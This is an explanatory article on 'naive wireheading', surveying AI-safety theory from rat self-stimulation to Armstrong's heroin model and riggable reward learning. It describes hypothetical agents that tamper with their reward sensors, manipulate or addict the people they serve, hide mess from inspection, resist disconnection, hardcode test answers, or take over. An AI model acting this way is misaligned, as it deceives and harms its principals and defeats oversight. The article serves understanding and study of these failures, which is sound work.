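# Naive wireheading: AI agents that make people want what is already easy to satisfy, and how this differs from preference manipulation

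## Reward, preferences and the meanings of wireheading

Naive wireheading is a hypothetical failure of an artificial agent whose task is to satisfy a person's preferences. The agent can change the world to fit what the person wants, but it can also change what the person wants. The easiest way to do the latter is to give the person a preference that is already satisfied, such as wanting light to travel faster than 100 metres per second. Light travels at about 300 million metres per second, so if this were the person's only preference, the agent would keep a perfect score without doing anything more.

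Naive wireheading is a deliberately crude thought experiment. Its name comes from the older idea of the wirehead, which began with experiments in which rats pressed pedals to stimulate their own brains. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) applied the word to machines that tamper with their own rewards, and some also apply it to machines that tamper with people. Distinguishing these uses requires a few terms from machine learning.

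### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent receives observations and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from its observations so far. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world or each action, and designers train or build the agent to make the sum of those numbers large. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and the training procedure shifts its policy towards those that led to more reward. An agent trained this way may never compute anything about reward when it acts, and researchers dispute whether today's trained systems do. The agents in the theoretical work below are easier to reason about because their designers define them as reward-maximising, meaning that each one predicts the reward from each possible action and takes the best.

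Writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies — and experts are worried* (2021) describes a kitchen robot whose owner wants a clean kitchen. The owner rewards the robot for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, which seems like a close enough measure of cleaning, but comes home to find it pouring the fluid down the sink.

Suppose the owner tries again and fits a dirt sensor that sends the robot a 1 when it detects no dirt and a 0 otherwise. If the robot maximises this reward signal, it can get the maximum reward by putting tape over the sensor. The robot could instead maximise a function of the world. It would then keep a model of the kitchen, update it from whatever evidence it has, and score its plans by how clean the kitchen would be according to the model. This robot would gain nothing from the tape, because its model predicts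 that the kitchen would still be dirty with the sensor covered. Much of the older debate on wireheading is about this difference.

### Learning the reward from a person

Instead of writing the rule, the owner could also have the robot use reward learning, which means inferring a reward function from what people do, say or choose. If the robot sees the owner wash the wine glasses by hand while the dishwasher is empty, it raises its estimate of how much the owner cares about the glasses. This inference requires a model of human behaviour, an assumption about how preferences produce actions, and the result depends heavily on which model the robot uses. If it assumes that people always act rationally, it will treat a greasy pan left in the sink overnight as evidence that the owner wants the pan there, whereas a model that allows for tiredness would let it infer very little about the owner's preferences.

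An assistance game turns this into a problem with two players. The owner and the robot share one payoff, which measures how well things go by the owner's preferences. The owner knows those preferences, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over them, so it earns a higher payoff if it watches and asks before it throws anything away. Researchers also call this set-up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It is "inverse" because the robot infers rewards from behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns behaviour from rewards.

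In principle, this arrangement solves both of the owner's earlier problems. No one has to write the rule, and taping over a sensor doesn't raise the score, because the score depends on what the owner wants and on the actual state of the kitchen. However, this also means that a change in what the owner wants can change the score.

### From rats to machines

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, aimed an electrode at a region of a rat's midbrain and missed. Thompson's (1999) memoir *James Olds*, written for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Olds gave the rat a mild shock through the electrode whenever it entered one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back. By the next day he could draw it to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then starved the rat for 24 hours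 and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at both ends and the shock at a point halfway along the right arm. The rat went to that point and stopped, never reaching the food.

Olds and Milner (1954) published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Later experiments let the rats deliver the current themselves. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box with a pedal that closed the circuit. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or fewer after that. With current in a rewarding spot, it stepped on the pedal 200 or more times in the first hour, and with the electrode in one part of the midbrain, rates reached 7,000 an hour. Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to get from one pedal to another. Well-fed rats put up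 with far more painful foot shocks for the brain current than hungry rats did for food.

According to The Next Web, no rat died in the original experiments, and the story that they starved spread as a rumour before a 1971 study seemed to confirm it. Many retellings still include the deaths, among them Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety. One of Olds's rats stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down on their own when they had the pedal all day. Neuroscientists have since questioned the word "pleasure", and suggest that the current may have produced craving without enjoyment. The distinction matters here because wanting something and being pleased by it can also occur separately when a machine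 acts on a person.

The word "wirehead" came from fiction, where Larry Niven used it in his 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". By the time it reached AI it had a general meaning, which AISafety.info explains by imagining a counter in the agent's head that registers how satisfied the agent is. The counter normally goes up when the agent achieves something. Wireheading, in this classic sense, is reaching in and turning the counter up directly.

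Yampolskiy's two historical examples in machines both come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries, partly by revising its own rules of judgement. Lenat would leave it running overnight and sometimes found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule emerged that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers, which raised its own rating. Researchers still apply the term to machines, as in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), which uses it for a language model that games the measurement when its own grading of its work feeds into its reward.

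### The delusion box

The classic theoretical treatment dates from 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could rewrite its own input. They start from an agent that has unlimited computing power and weighs every environment consistent with its experience. It values a history of interaction h by a recursion:

v(h) = w · u(h) + the largest v(ha) over all actions a

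v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here u is the utility of the history so far, w is a weight on that step, and ρ is the probability that the agent assigns to an observation after an action. The agent considers every possible future and picks the action whose futures are best on average. For a reinforcement-learning agent, u is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1, and w is 1 for a fixed number of coming steps, called the agent's optimisation horizon, and 0 afterwards. The agent receives the reward as one part of its observation.

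Ring and Orseau then place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, so that everything the world outputs passes through the box first. Each of the agent's actions now combines an ordinary act in the world with a small program that the box runs on the incoming observations. At the start, the program copies its input unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs a reward of 1 regardless of what happens in the world.

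The agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to that, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least p, since the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), which assumes the full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better when p is greater than 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will switch by the time p passes two thirds, and one that expects 0.9 by the time it passes about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch only until the agent has explored enough to be nearly sure the box exists.

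Ring and Orseau put three other agents in the same position, and two of them also use the box. A goal-seeking agent whose success is judged only by its observations programs the box to produce the shortest string of observations that passes the test. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation programs the box to produce something predictable. The optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from inputs it wrote itself. These arguments concern idealised agents, and Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs.

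They compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent need only falsify its reward and can leave its other observations intact, so it stays as capable as before. In a second stage, they let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified version of that world, the reinforcement-learning agent's best policy is identical to that of an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact, because maximum reward is guaranteed as long as the code survives. A wireheaded machine might therefore be harmless, if it simply stopped working, or it might be a powerful system that acts against anyone who could disconnect it. AISafety.info mentions both outcomes and adds that some researchers doubt that AI systems will wirehead themselves at all.

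Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts the result for agents with a reward signal and calls the box a precise analogy to the rat's lever. His solution is an agent like the second kitchen robot, whose utility is a function of its model of the world. He uses himself as an example. He does not take up methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now. This approach requires the agent's model to be accurate, though Hibbard thinks an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first, such as drying its hair with a pistol.

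### When the score is a person's satisfaction

Hibbard's remedy protects the score by making it a function of the world, which leaves the agent no signal to falsify. But suppose the score measures how well the world matches what a certain person wants at the time of scoring. That person's wants are also part of the world, so the agent can raise the score by changing them. Its model of the world is still accurate, because the person does now want something else and has it. Whereas an agent in the delusion box tampers with its own input, this agent acts on the person, who has become part of the scoring system.

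Yampolskiy lists changing people's values among the ways a machine might wirehead. He argues that unless something outside a person validates their values, changing the values to fit the world is as valid a solution as changing the world to fit the values. People strongly prefer to have the world changed, but that preference can also be changed. A machine could then collect its reward for making humanity happy without doing any difficult work.

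AISafety.info describes a related case in which a powerful AI with the goal of making humans happy pumps them full of heroin. This is similar to the rats, because the aim is a feeling and the drug produces it. Naive wireheading doesn't have to involve any feeling. The person who wants light to travel faster than 100 metres per second may be listless or miserable, but that doesn't lower the agent's score, because the score counts satisfied preferences and this preference is satisfied.

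The phrase "naive wireheading" comes from a comment on *Heroin model*, a 2016 forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong about an assistance-game agent that ends up forcing heroin on the person it serves. Armstrong had described this as making preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter objected that most readers would take that description to mean naive wireheading, with the speed of light as the example, whereas Armstrong's agent had a different problem. The phrase never became standard, and other writers use "wireheading" both more broadly and more narrowly, but it is a convenient label for the bluntest case.

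The kitchen robot, now scored on the owner's satisfaction, can score well in four ways without doing what the owner would call its job. It can make the owner want only that light be fast, which is naive wireheading. It can misread the owner's preferences by treating them as fixed, so that when it puts sugar in every meal and the owner asks for more, it infers that the owner always liked sugar. It can gradually shape the owner's preferences, lowering their standards over many months because an owner who minds grease less will score it higher later. Or it can leave the owner's preferences unchanged and get a high rating by hiding the dirty plates in a cupboard before the owner comes in to look.

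## How naive wireheading works: the agent picks the goal it will be scored on

A robot that makes its owner care only about the speed of light is correctly following a scoring rule that lets it choose the goal it is scored on. Armstrong wrote out this rule in a short post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He argues that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give a person almost any set of values.

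For an AI with the task "satisfy human preferences", the post describes the usual mistake as a sum over utilities. A utility function u assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person holding u would prefer. The faulty objective takes a set U of these functions and adds up, for each one, "maximise u if the human agrees to maximise u". In symbols, the score of an outcome w is

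score(w) = the sum, over all u in U, of A(u, w) · u(w)

where A(u, w) is 1 if the human agrees to maximise u in outcome w, and 0 if not.

A designer who doesn't know what the owner wants can list every possibility and let the owner's agreement pick the right one. This would work if the owner's preferences were fixed. A would be 1 for a single u and 0 for the rest, so the robot could raise its score only by raising that u.

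But A depends on w, and w includes everything the robot has done to the owner, so the robot can also raise its score by changing which term remains. For each u in the set, it can estimate how likely it is to get the owner to agree to u and how high it could then push u. It does best by steering towards the u with the best combination of the two. The owner's original preference is one of the candidates, and its only advantage is that the robot doesn't have to persuade the owner to adopt it.

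### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The owner of the kitchen robot wants the kitchen clean by evening, which scores 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The owner could instead want light to travel faster than 100 metres per second, which is scored the same way. The robot has one day. It can either clean, which succeeds with probability 0.6 because the grease is old, or spend the day trying to change what the owner wants, which with probability 0.95 leaves the owner caring only about the speed of light. If that attempt fails, the owner still wants a clean kitchen and comes home to a dirty one.

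If the robot cleans, the owner keeps the kitchen preference, so the expected score is 0.6. Light is fast in this case too, but the owner doesn't care about it, so that term is multiplied by 0. If the robot edits the owner, the expected score is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The robot therefore edits the owner, even though this plan is worth nothing by the preference the owner held that morning.

Making the robot better at cleaning would not necessarily make it choose to clean. It goes back to cleaning only if it becomes more likely to succeed at cleaning than at the edit, and a more capable robot would presumably improve at both.

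### The choice depends on the units

The example also assumed that a satisfied wish about light counts for as much as a satisfied wish about the kitchen. Utility functions have no common unit. If a function u fits one person's preferences, 2u and u − 1000 fit them equally well, because all three rank outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order. An agent that can't influence the owner would act the same way whichever version its designer wrote down.

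Armstrong points out that this stops being true once the agent can influence the owner. Shifting or rescaling one of the utilities makes a high value on that utility easier or harder to reach, and so changes which one the agent prefers the owner to hold. The table shows the kitchen example with the same actions and probabilities.

| Kitchen dirty / clean | Light slow / fast | Expected score for cleaning | Expected score for editing | Robot's choice |
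|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | edit |
| 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.475 | clean |
| 0 / 1 | −1 / 0 | 0.6 | 0 | clean |
| 10 / 11 | 0 / 1 | 10.6 | 1.45 | clean |
| −10 / −9 | 0 / 1 | −9.4 | 0.45 | edit |

Every row describes an owner with the same wishes. On the scale in the last row, the robot would edit the owner even if it could clean the kitchen with certainty, because a clean kitchen is worth only −9.

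The commenter who introduced the speed-of-light example in the discussion of *Heroin model* raised the same difficulty, doubting that a precise argument for preference manipulation would survive the fact that r and r − 1000 are indistinguishable. Armstrong agreed that utility functions need some sort of normalisation before they are compared, but he left the method open, and the result here depends on it. One obvious rule gives each utility function a 0 for the worst outcome the agent can bring about and a 1 for the best. This rule fails for the wish about light, because light is equally fast in all those outcomes, so the worst and the best are the same. Another rule gives every satisfied preference a 1 and every unsatisfied preference a 0, so the trivial wish gets a perfect score. A designer asked to maximise the share of satisfied preferences would probably choose this second rule.

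### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong hoped to use this sensitivity as a warning sign. If an AI does better with a human who maximises u, it presumably has to work hard to turn the human into one, and a small change in the AI's objective would make it work towards a v-maximiser instead. In an honest learning process, by contrast, the human's final values shouldn't depend much on the numbers the AI started with. A designer could therefore rescale some utilities, in ways that wouldn't affect an AI without influence, and check whether the human would end up wanting something else.

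The check works if the AI can only produce what Armstrong calls an engineered fanatic, meaning a person remade to hold one particular set of values. Suppose the kitchen robot has a third option, making the owner care only about having one clean cup, which it can then wash with probability 0.9. On the original scale, the robot makes the owner a fanatic about light, for an expected score of 0.95. If the designer halves the value of the wish about light, the robot makes the owner a fanatic about the cup, for 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which still beats cleaning the whole kitchen. The owner's obsession changes with the scale, so the designer can tell something is wrong.

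However, the robot might turn the owner into a yes-man, who agrees to anything it suggests. It would then suggest the wish about light on one scale and the wish about the cup on the other. It does the same thing to the owner in both cases, and has a reason to do so under a wide variety of objectives. Armstrong concludes that his idea fails here. A yes-man is also useful to an agent that doesn't yet know which goal will be easiest, because the agent can wait to make its suggestion until it finds out.

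He sketches how an AI might get there in the discussion of *Heroin model*. Once the AI has a person addicted, it can ask whether their true reward function is r and offer heroin for a yes. If the AI assumes people answer rationally, it can take the yes as proof of whatever r it named.

### What has to be in place

Naive wireheading works only if the objective depends on the owner's preferences after the agent has acted. If the kitchen robot's score depended on what the owner wanted that morning, changing the owner's preferences would score 0 and the robot would clean.

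The agent also needs a way of changing preferences that is reliable enough to score better than honest work. In the example, any method that works less than 60% of the time has a lower expected score than cleaning. The case remains hypothetical partly because nobody knows of a conversation that would leave a person caring only about the speed of light.

How far ahead the robot plans matters when the edit lowers the score at first. Suppose the robot spends the whole first day working on the owner, while the kitchen stays dirty and the score is 0, and goes back to cleaning if the edit fails. If the robot plans only one day ahead, cleaning is worth 0.6 and editing 0. Over two days, cleaning is worth 1.2 and editing 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98. Over three days, cleaning is worth 1.8 and editing 1.96, and editing's lead grows with each additional day.

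Finally, naive wireheading requires the goals to be on scales that let an easy goal score higher than the real one. A designer can't rely on the scales to prevent this, because there is no correct unit for setting them.

### Bending the evidence and leaving the person alone

An agent that can't change its principal may still be able to change what it learns about its principal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that doesn't know its principal's utility function and has to infer it from the reward it receives. The agent can reach either a neutral position or a lost one, and it can also make its reward sensor show any value it chooses.

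There are two candidate utility functions. The neutral position is worth 0 under both, while losing is worth −1 under the true function and 1 under the false one. The agent correctly starts out believing that the true function is more likely, with probability 2/3 against 1/3. The expected value of losing is then 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should stay in the neutral position.

But the agent scores each action by the utility function that it will believe in afterwards:

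V(a) = the sum, over s, r and u, of B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

B is the agent's prediction of the state s and sensor reading r that will follow an action a. C is its belief about which utility function is the true one, given s and r. In C the agent treats the reading as accurate, while in B it correctly predicts what a reset sensor will show.

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets the sensor to 1. A loss could never earn 1 under the true function, so the evidence rules that function out, and C gives the false one a probability of 1. Under the false function, losing is worth 1, whereas the neutral position is worth 0 however the agent sets the sensor. The agent therefore loses on purpose, even though the principal hasn't changed and still wants it to win.

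The structure is the same as in Armstrong's sum, except that the agent's later belief takes the place of the human's agreement. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would, so it gains nothing by inferring the principal's utility from the reward. They expect the same problem when an agent learns from a person's actions or advice, since it can tamper with its observations of those too. They propose restricting which actions the agent may consider.

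### Riggable and influenceable learning

Changing the owner and bending the evidence are both ways of steering a learning process towards an easier answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give general definitions that cover both. They study an agent that learns its reward function and acts on it at the same time. A learning process, in their terms, is a rule that takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible reward function R. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

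V(π) = the sum, over all h, of P(h | π) · (the sum, over all R, of P(R | h) · R(h))

The inner sum is Armstrong's faulty objective, with a probability where he had agreement.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if some fact about the environment settles the reward function and the agent's history only provides information about that fact. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each environment μ such that

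P(R | h) = the sum, over all μ, of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If the agent has to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, its actions can help it find out what the reward is but can't change it. If it has to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the reward itself.

A weaker property is being unriggable. The process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same for every policy at every point in the interaction. If some policy can shift this average, the process is riggable. The agent can still learn a lot from an unriggable process, but it can't expect in advance to learn something in particular. Everitt and Hutter illustrate a similar principle with a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't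 give any information about whether there is milk, although looking should.

The main example in *Pitfalls* is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know on what, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

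In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. This is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career.

Agents can manipulate unriggable processes too. For example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. It will be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has an even chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

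A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the career. A child who knows the parents' answers still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1. But asking the mother is worse for a future banker, who gets 9 where 10 was possible, and for a future doctor, who gets 0 where 1 was possible. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. A relabelling can be a change of scale or zero point, as in the kitchen table above, or a more general reshuffling that preserves averages. So a riggable process may look harmless with one set of numbers and fail badly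 with another.

They tested this in simulation with agents in a small grid. Money lay one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move cost 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared a standard agent, which had to ask in order to learn, with an agent that treated what the mother would say as a fact about the world.

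When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent walked to the mother and back before it collected the money, and scored 9.5 points. It already knew what she would say, but only asking could change its reward function. The comparison agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, its reward was an even mix of the rewards for the two careers, so taking the money was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under this reward. Under the correct reward it scored −0.1, while the comparison agent scored 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope. A kitchen robot might avoid asking its owner questions for the same reason, if an owner who hasn't yet decided is easier to satisfy.

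These problems arise because humans can modify the learning process while it runs, which is also what makes reward learning attractive. Armstrong and colleagues write that such a process will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to define in advance what counts as the answer, including what "asking" and "parent" mean.

### Parfit's addictive drug

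Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades earlier in theories of well-being. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), considers theories on which a person's life goes better the more it fulfils their desires. Summative versions add a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one, each proportional in size to the desire's strength.

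Parfit imagines telling a believer in the summative theory that he is about to improve their life by injecting them with an addictive drug. They will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will supply the drug for life. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, and the rest of their days will go on as before. They would prefer not to be addicted, and will always mildly regret it. If, for illustration, the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the daily regret a strength of 2, the addict gains 8 points a day. The theory therefore implies that Parfit has improved their life, which he finds implausible.

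Parfit's addict is closer to Armstrong's engineered fanatic than to a person who cares only about light, because somebody has to keep supplying the drug. The addict also keeps all their old desires. The addiction scores higher because the new desire is intense as well as easy to fulfil, and its intensity plays the same role as the choice of scale in the kitchen example.

Parfit's fix is to count only global preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. The wish not to be an addict is global, but each morning's craving isn't. He rejects the more obvious fix of ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have, because someone in great pain would also prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, and that desire surely counts.

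In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood doubts that someone could strongly want the injection, notice that they are getting it and still feel no pleasure, especially since Parfit himself explains pleasure in terms of desire. If the injection is pleasant and harmless, the case starts to resemble a friend introducing someone to a food that they come to crave and can always get.

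Heathwood's own example is closer to the kitchen robot. A billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to them. A "complacency pill" will gradually make them want all of it, and they will end up with far more of their desires fulfilled than in their present life. The new life is better if each life is scored by the desires the person would have in it. Heathwood accepts this, although he wouldn't take the offer himself and doesn't think that refusing is irrational. The old life is better if both are scored by the desires the person has now, but that method also implies that nobody would benefit from trying an unfamiliar cuisine that they don't currently want but would love.

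Heathwood's position is a problem for anyone who wants to build an agent that simply does what is best for people by their own desires. If he is right, some changes to people's desires leave them better off by that standard, and the objection to those changes has to rest on something else, such as the fact that the person would refuse them.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects that training doesn't generally produce agents that choose their actions by the reward they predict. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training. Suppose training rewards an agent for putting away trash. By the time the agent understands that it could press its own reward button, it already has goals involving trash. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce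 button-pressing and leave the trash where it is, so it doesn't press it.

By the same reasoning, a kitchen robot trained on its owner's satisfaction might come to aim for clean counters rather than satisfaction itself. Making the owner care only about light would then not help the robot achieve its goal.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy based on the reward its actions received, without planning in a model of the world. Critics reply that other methods do include planning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, looks ahead through possible moves and picks those most likely to lead to a win, which is what it is rewarded for. The critics also note that the older warnings about wireheading mostly concerned systems that plan for long-term results and keep learning as they act.

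In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a view close to Turner's, even for agents that plan by design. He describes such an agent as having desires and a simple "demon" that edits them whenever they don't match the reward that arrives. The agent plans according to its current desires. If it learns early on that candy brings reward, it comes to desire candy. It may later learn that certain signals in its own head predict the same reward, but by then its predictions are accurate, so the demon has no mismatch to correct and no new desire forms.

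Byrnes expects that some agents will acquire a weak drive to wirehead, meaning they want more reward, other things being equal. He thinks a strong drive, where the agent cares only about reward, is less likely. He also cites *Pitfalls* as a case of experts talking loosely, as if agents made plans to maximise future reward. This criticism affects how many real systems the theorems describe, but not the theorems themselves, because Armstrong and colleagues define their agent as one that maximises the value of its learning process.

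Turner now thinks it somewhat more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will end up pursuing reward, because language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen their existing thoughts about it. He still predicts that standard training won't produce such a system spontaneously. He also distinguishes pursuing reward from the cheating that researchers often observe, such as a model writing a test's expected answers into its code. The model has found an unintended way to pass, but this doesn't show that it is pursuing the reward signal. Even a model that mentions reward in its reasoning may mean only that it is trying to do well.

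Threat scenarios still assume the stronger possibility. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an imaginary AI system called Alex. Its developers punish the misbehaviour they catch, which selects for misbehaviour that is harder to detect, and Alex eventually takes over in pursuit of reward-related goals.

Turner's objection applies more strongly to naive wireheading than to cruder kinds of influence. Trial and error can reinforce a habit of flattering the owner without any foresight, as long as the agent happens to try flattery and it raises the score. Trial and error is very unlikely to find a way of making someone care only about the speed of light, so an agent would have to work out in advance that doing this would raise its score. The objection is weakest against agents designed to plan directly over an estimate of what people want, as in an assistance game,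 because the aim is then part of the design and doesn't have to emerge from training.

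## How an agent that treats preferences as fixed can still change them

An agent can engage in naive wireheading even if it is built to treat the person's preferences as a settled fact, like a reward that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. Such an agent should have nothing to gain from changing the person, but Armstrong wrote *Heroin model* to show that this design isn't enough. The assistance-game agent in his model treats human preferences as fixed and still forces heroin on the person.

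### The model

The AI can either force heroin on a human or not. The human then responds in one of five ways: strongly seeking out heroin (a++), seeking it out (a+), being indifferent (a0), avoiding it (a−) or strongly avoiding it (a−−). These responses have negligible value except as evidence of what the human prefers. In this world, the human will desperately seek out more heroin if forced to take it, and will otherwise take moderate steps to avoid it.

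The AI doesn't know the human's utility function, so it assigns probabilities to a set of candidates. The simple candidates range from U(++), for a human who strongly prefers heroin, to U(−−), for one who strongly prefers to avoid it. In a compound utility, the preference depends on what the AI does. U(++,−) describes a human who strongly prefers heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. There are 25 possible pairs of entries, but five repeat the same entry and are equivalent to the simple utilities, which leaves 20 compound ones.

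The AI needs a model, which Armstrong calls μ, of how a human's utilities relate to their behaviour. He picks the simplest model, in which the human is rational. The table shows what this model implies for four of the candidates.

| Utility | Value of forcing | Value of not forcing | Response after forcing | Response after not forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(++) | 2 | −2 | a++ | a++ |
| U(−) | −1 | 1 | a− | a− |
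| U(−−) | −2 | 2 | a−− | a−− |
| U(++,−) | 2 | 1 | a++ | a− |

Armstrong gives the AI a sensible starting point. It has a rough idea that humans think heroin is bad, and it considers simple utilities likelier than compound ones, so it assigns a probability of 0.45 to U(−−) and 0.45 to U(−). The remaining 0.1 covers everything else. Even if all of that 0.1 were on U(++), the candidate most favourable to heroin, the expected values would be:

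forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

not forcing: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

The true value of forcing is therefore below −1.15 and that of not forcing is above 1.15. The AI leaves the human alone.

Now suppose that, before it acts, the AI learns everything about how humans behave. It can predict that the human will respond with a++ to a forced dose and with a− to being left alone. U(−) and U(−−) wrongly predict that the human would avoid heroin even after a forced dose, and U(++) wrongly predicts that the human would seek heroin without one. Of all 25 candidates, only U(++,−) fits both facts, so its probability rises to 1, however small it was before. Forcing is now worth 2 and not forcing is worth 1, so the AI forces heroin on the human.

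### Why better prediction makes it worse

The AI predicts the human perfectly, but its model μ is wrong. In the true model, which Armstrong calls μ′, forced heroin overwrites the human's utility. Any human would then seek more heroin, whatever they wanted before, so this reaction is not evidence of what they wanted before.

With μ′, only the response to being left alone counts as evidence, and a− fits five candidates, U(−) and the four compound utilities with "−" in the second slot. U(−) started at 0.45 and the other four share at most 0.1, so U(−) now has a probability of at least 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Not forcing is worth 1 under all five. Forcing is worth at most 0.82 × (−1) + 0.18 × 2, or about −0.45. So, given the same facts, the AI with the better μ leaves the human alone.

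In most statistical learning, more data gradually corrects a bad starting assumption, but here it can't correct the assumption that the human is rational, because no behaviour contradicts it. If an action looks irrational, the AI can always find a more complicated utility function that makes it rational. The AI's prior belief that heroin is bad protected the human until the AI learned how addicts behave. Armstrong concludes that the AI can't in general learn the right μ by observation, and that its behaviour gets worse as its predictions improve.

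Whether the AI manipulates anyone also depends on μ. According to the AI's μ, the human always had the preference U(++,−), and the dose only puts them in a situation where they get more of what they already wanted. A designer who searched the AI's plans would find no intention to change the human's preferences. According to μ′, however, the AI replaces the human's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

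### The same utility minus 1000

That last description started the argument in the comments. The commenter who later brought up the speed of light thought the model didn't determine what the AI would do at all.

The human never decides whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour can show what they want after a forced dose and what they want without one, but not which situation they would prefer. Suppose the true utility is U(++,−) with 1000 subtracted from every outcome that follows a forced dose. Forcing is then worth −998 and not forcing is still worth 1. A rational human with this utility behaves exactly as they would under U(++,−), because once the AI has forced the dose, the 1000 is lost whatever they do, and seeking heroin is still better than not seeking it. The AI would force heroin if it learned the first utility and refrain if it learned the second, but only its prior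 can favour one over the other.

A general version of this point is standard in the literature on learning rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets it out for an expert whose behaviour follows a known, noisily optimal rule. Even unlimited data about the expert's behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential", which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Adding

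Φ(s) − β · (the expected value of Φ in the next state)

to the reward, where β is the discount on later rewards, leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. If Φ is −1000 in every state after a forced dose and 0 in every other state, these additions sum over time to the commenter's −1000. The ambiguity is harmless for predicting the human, who can't move between the two groups of states. But the AI chooses which group the human ends up in, so for the AI it decides everything.

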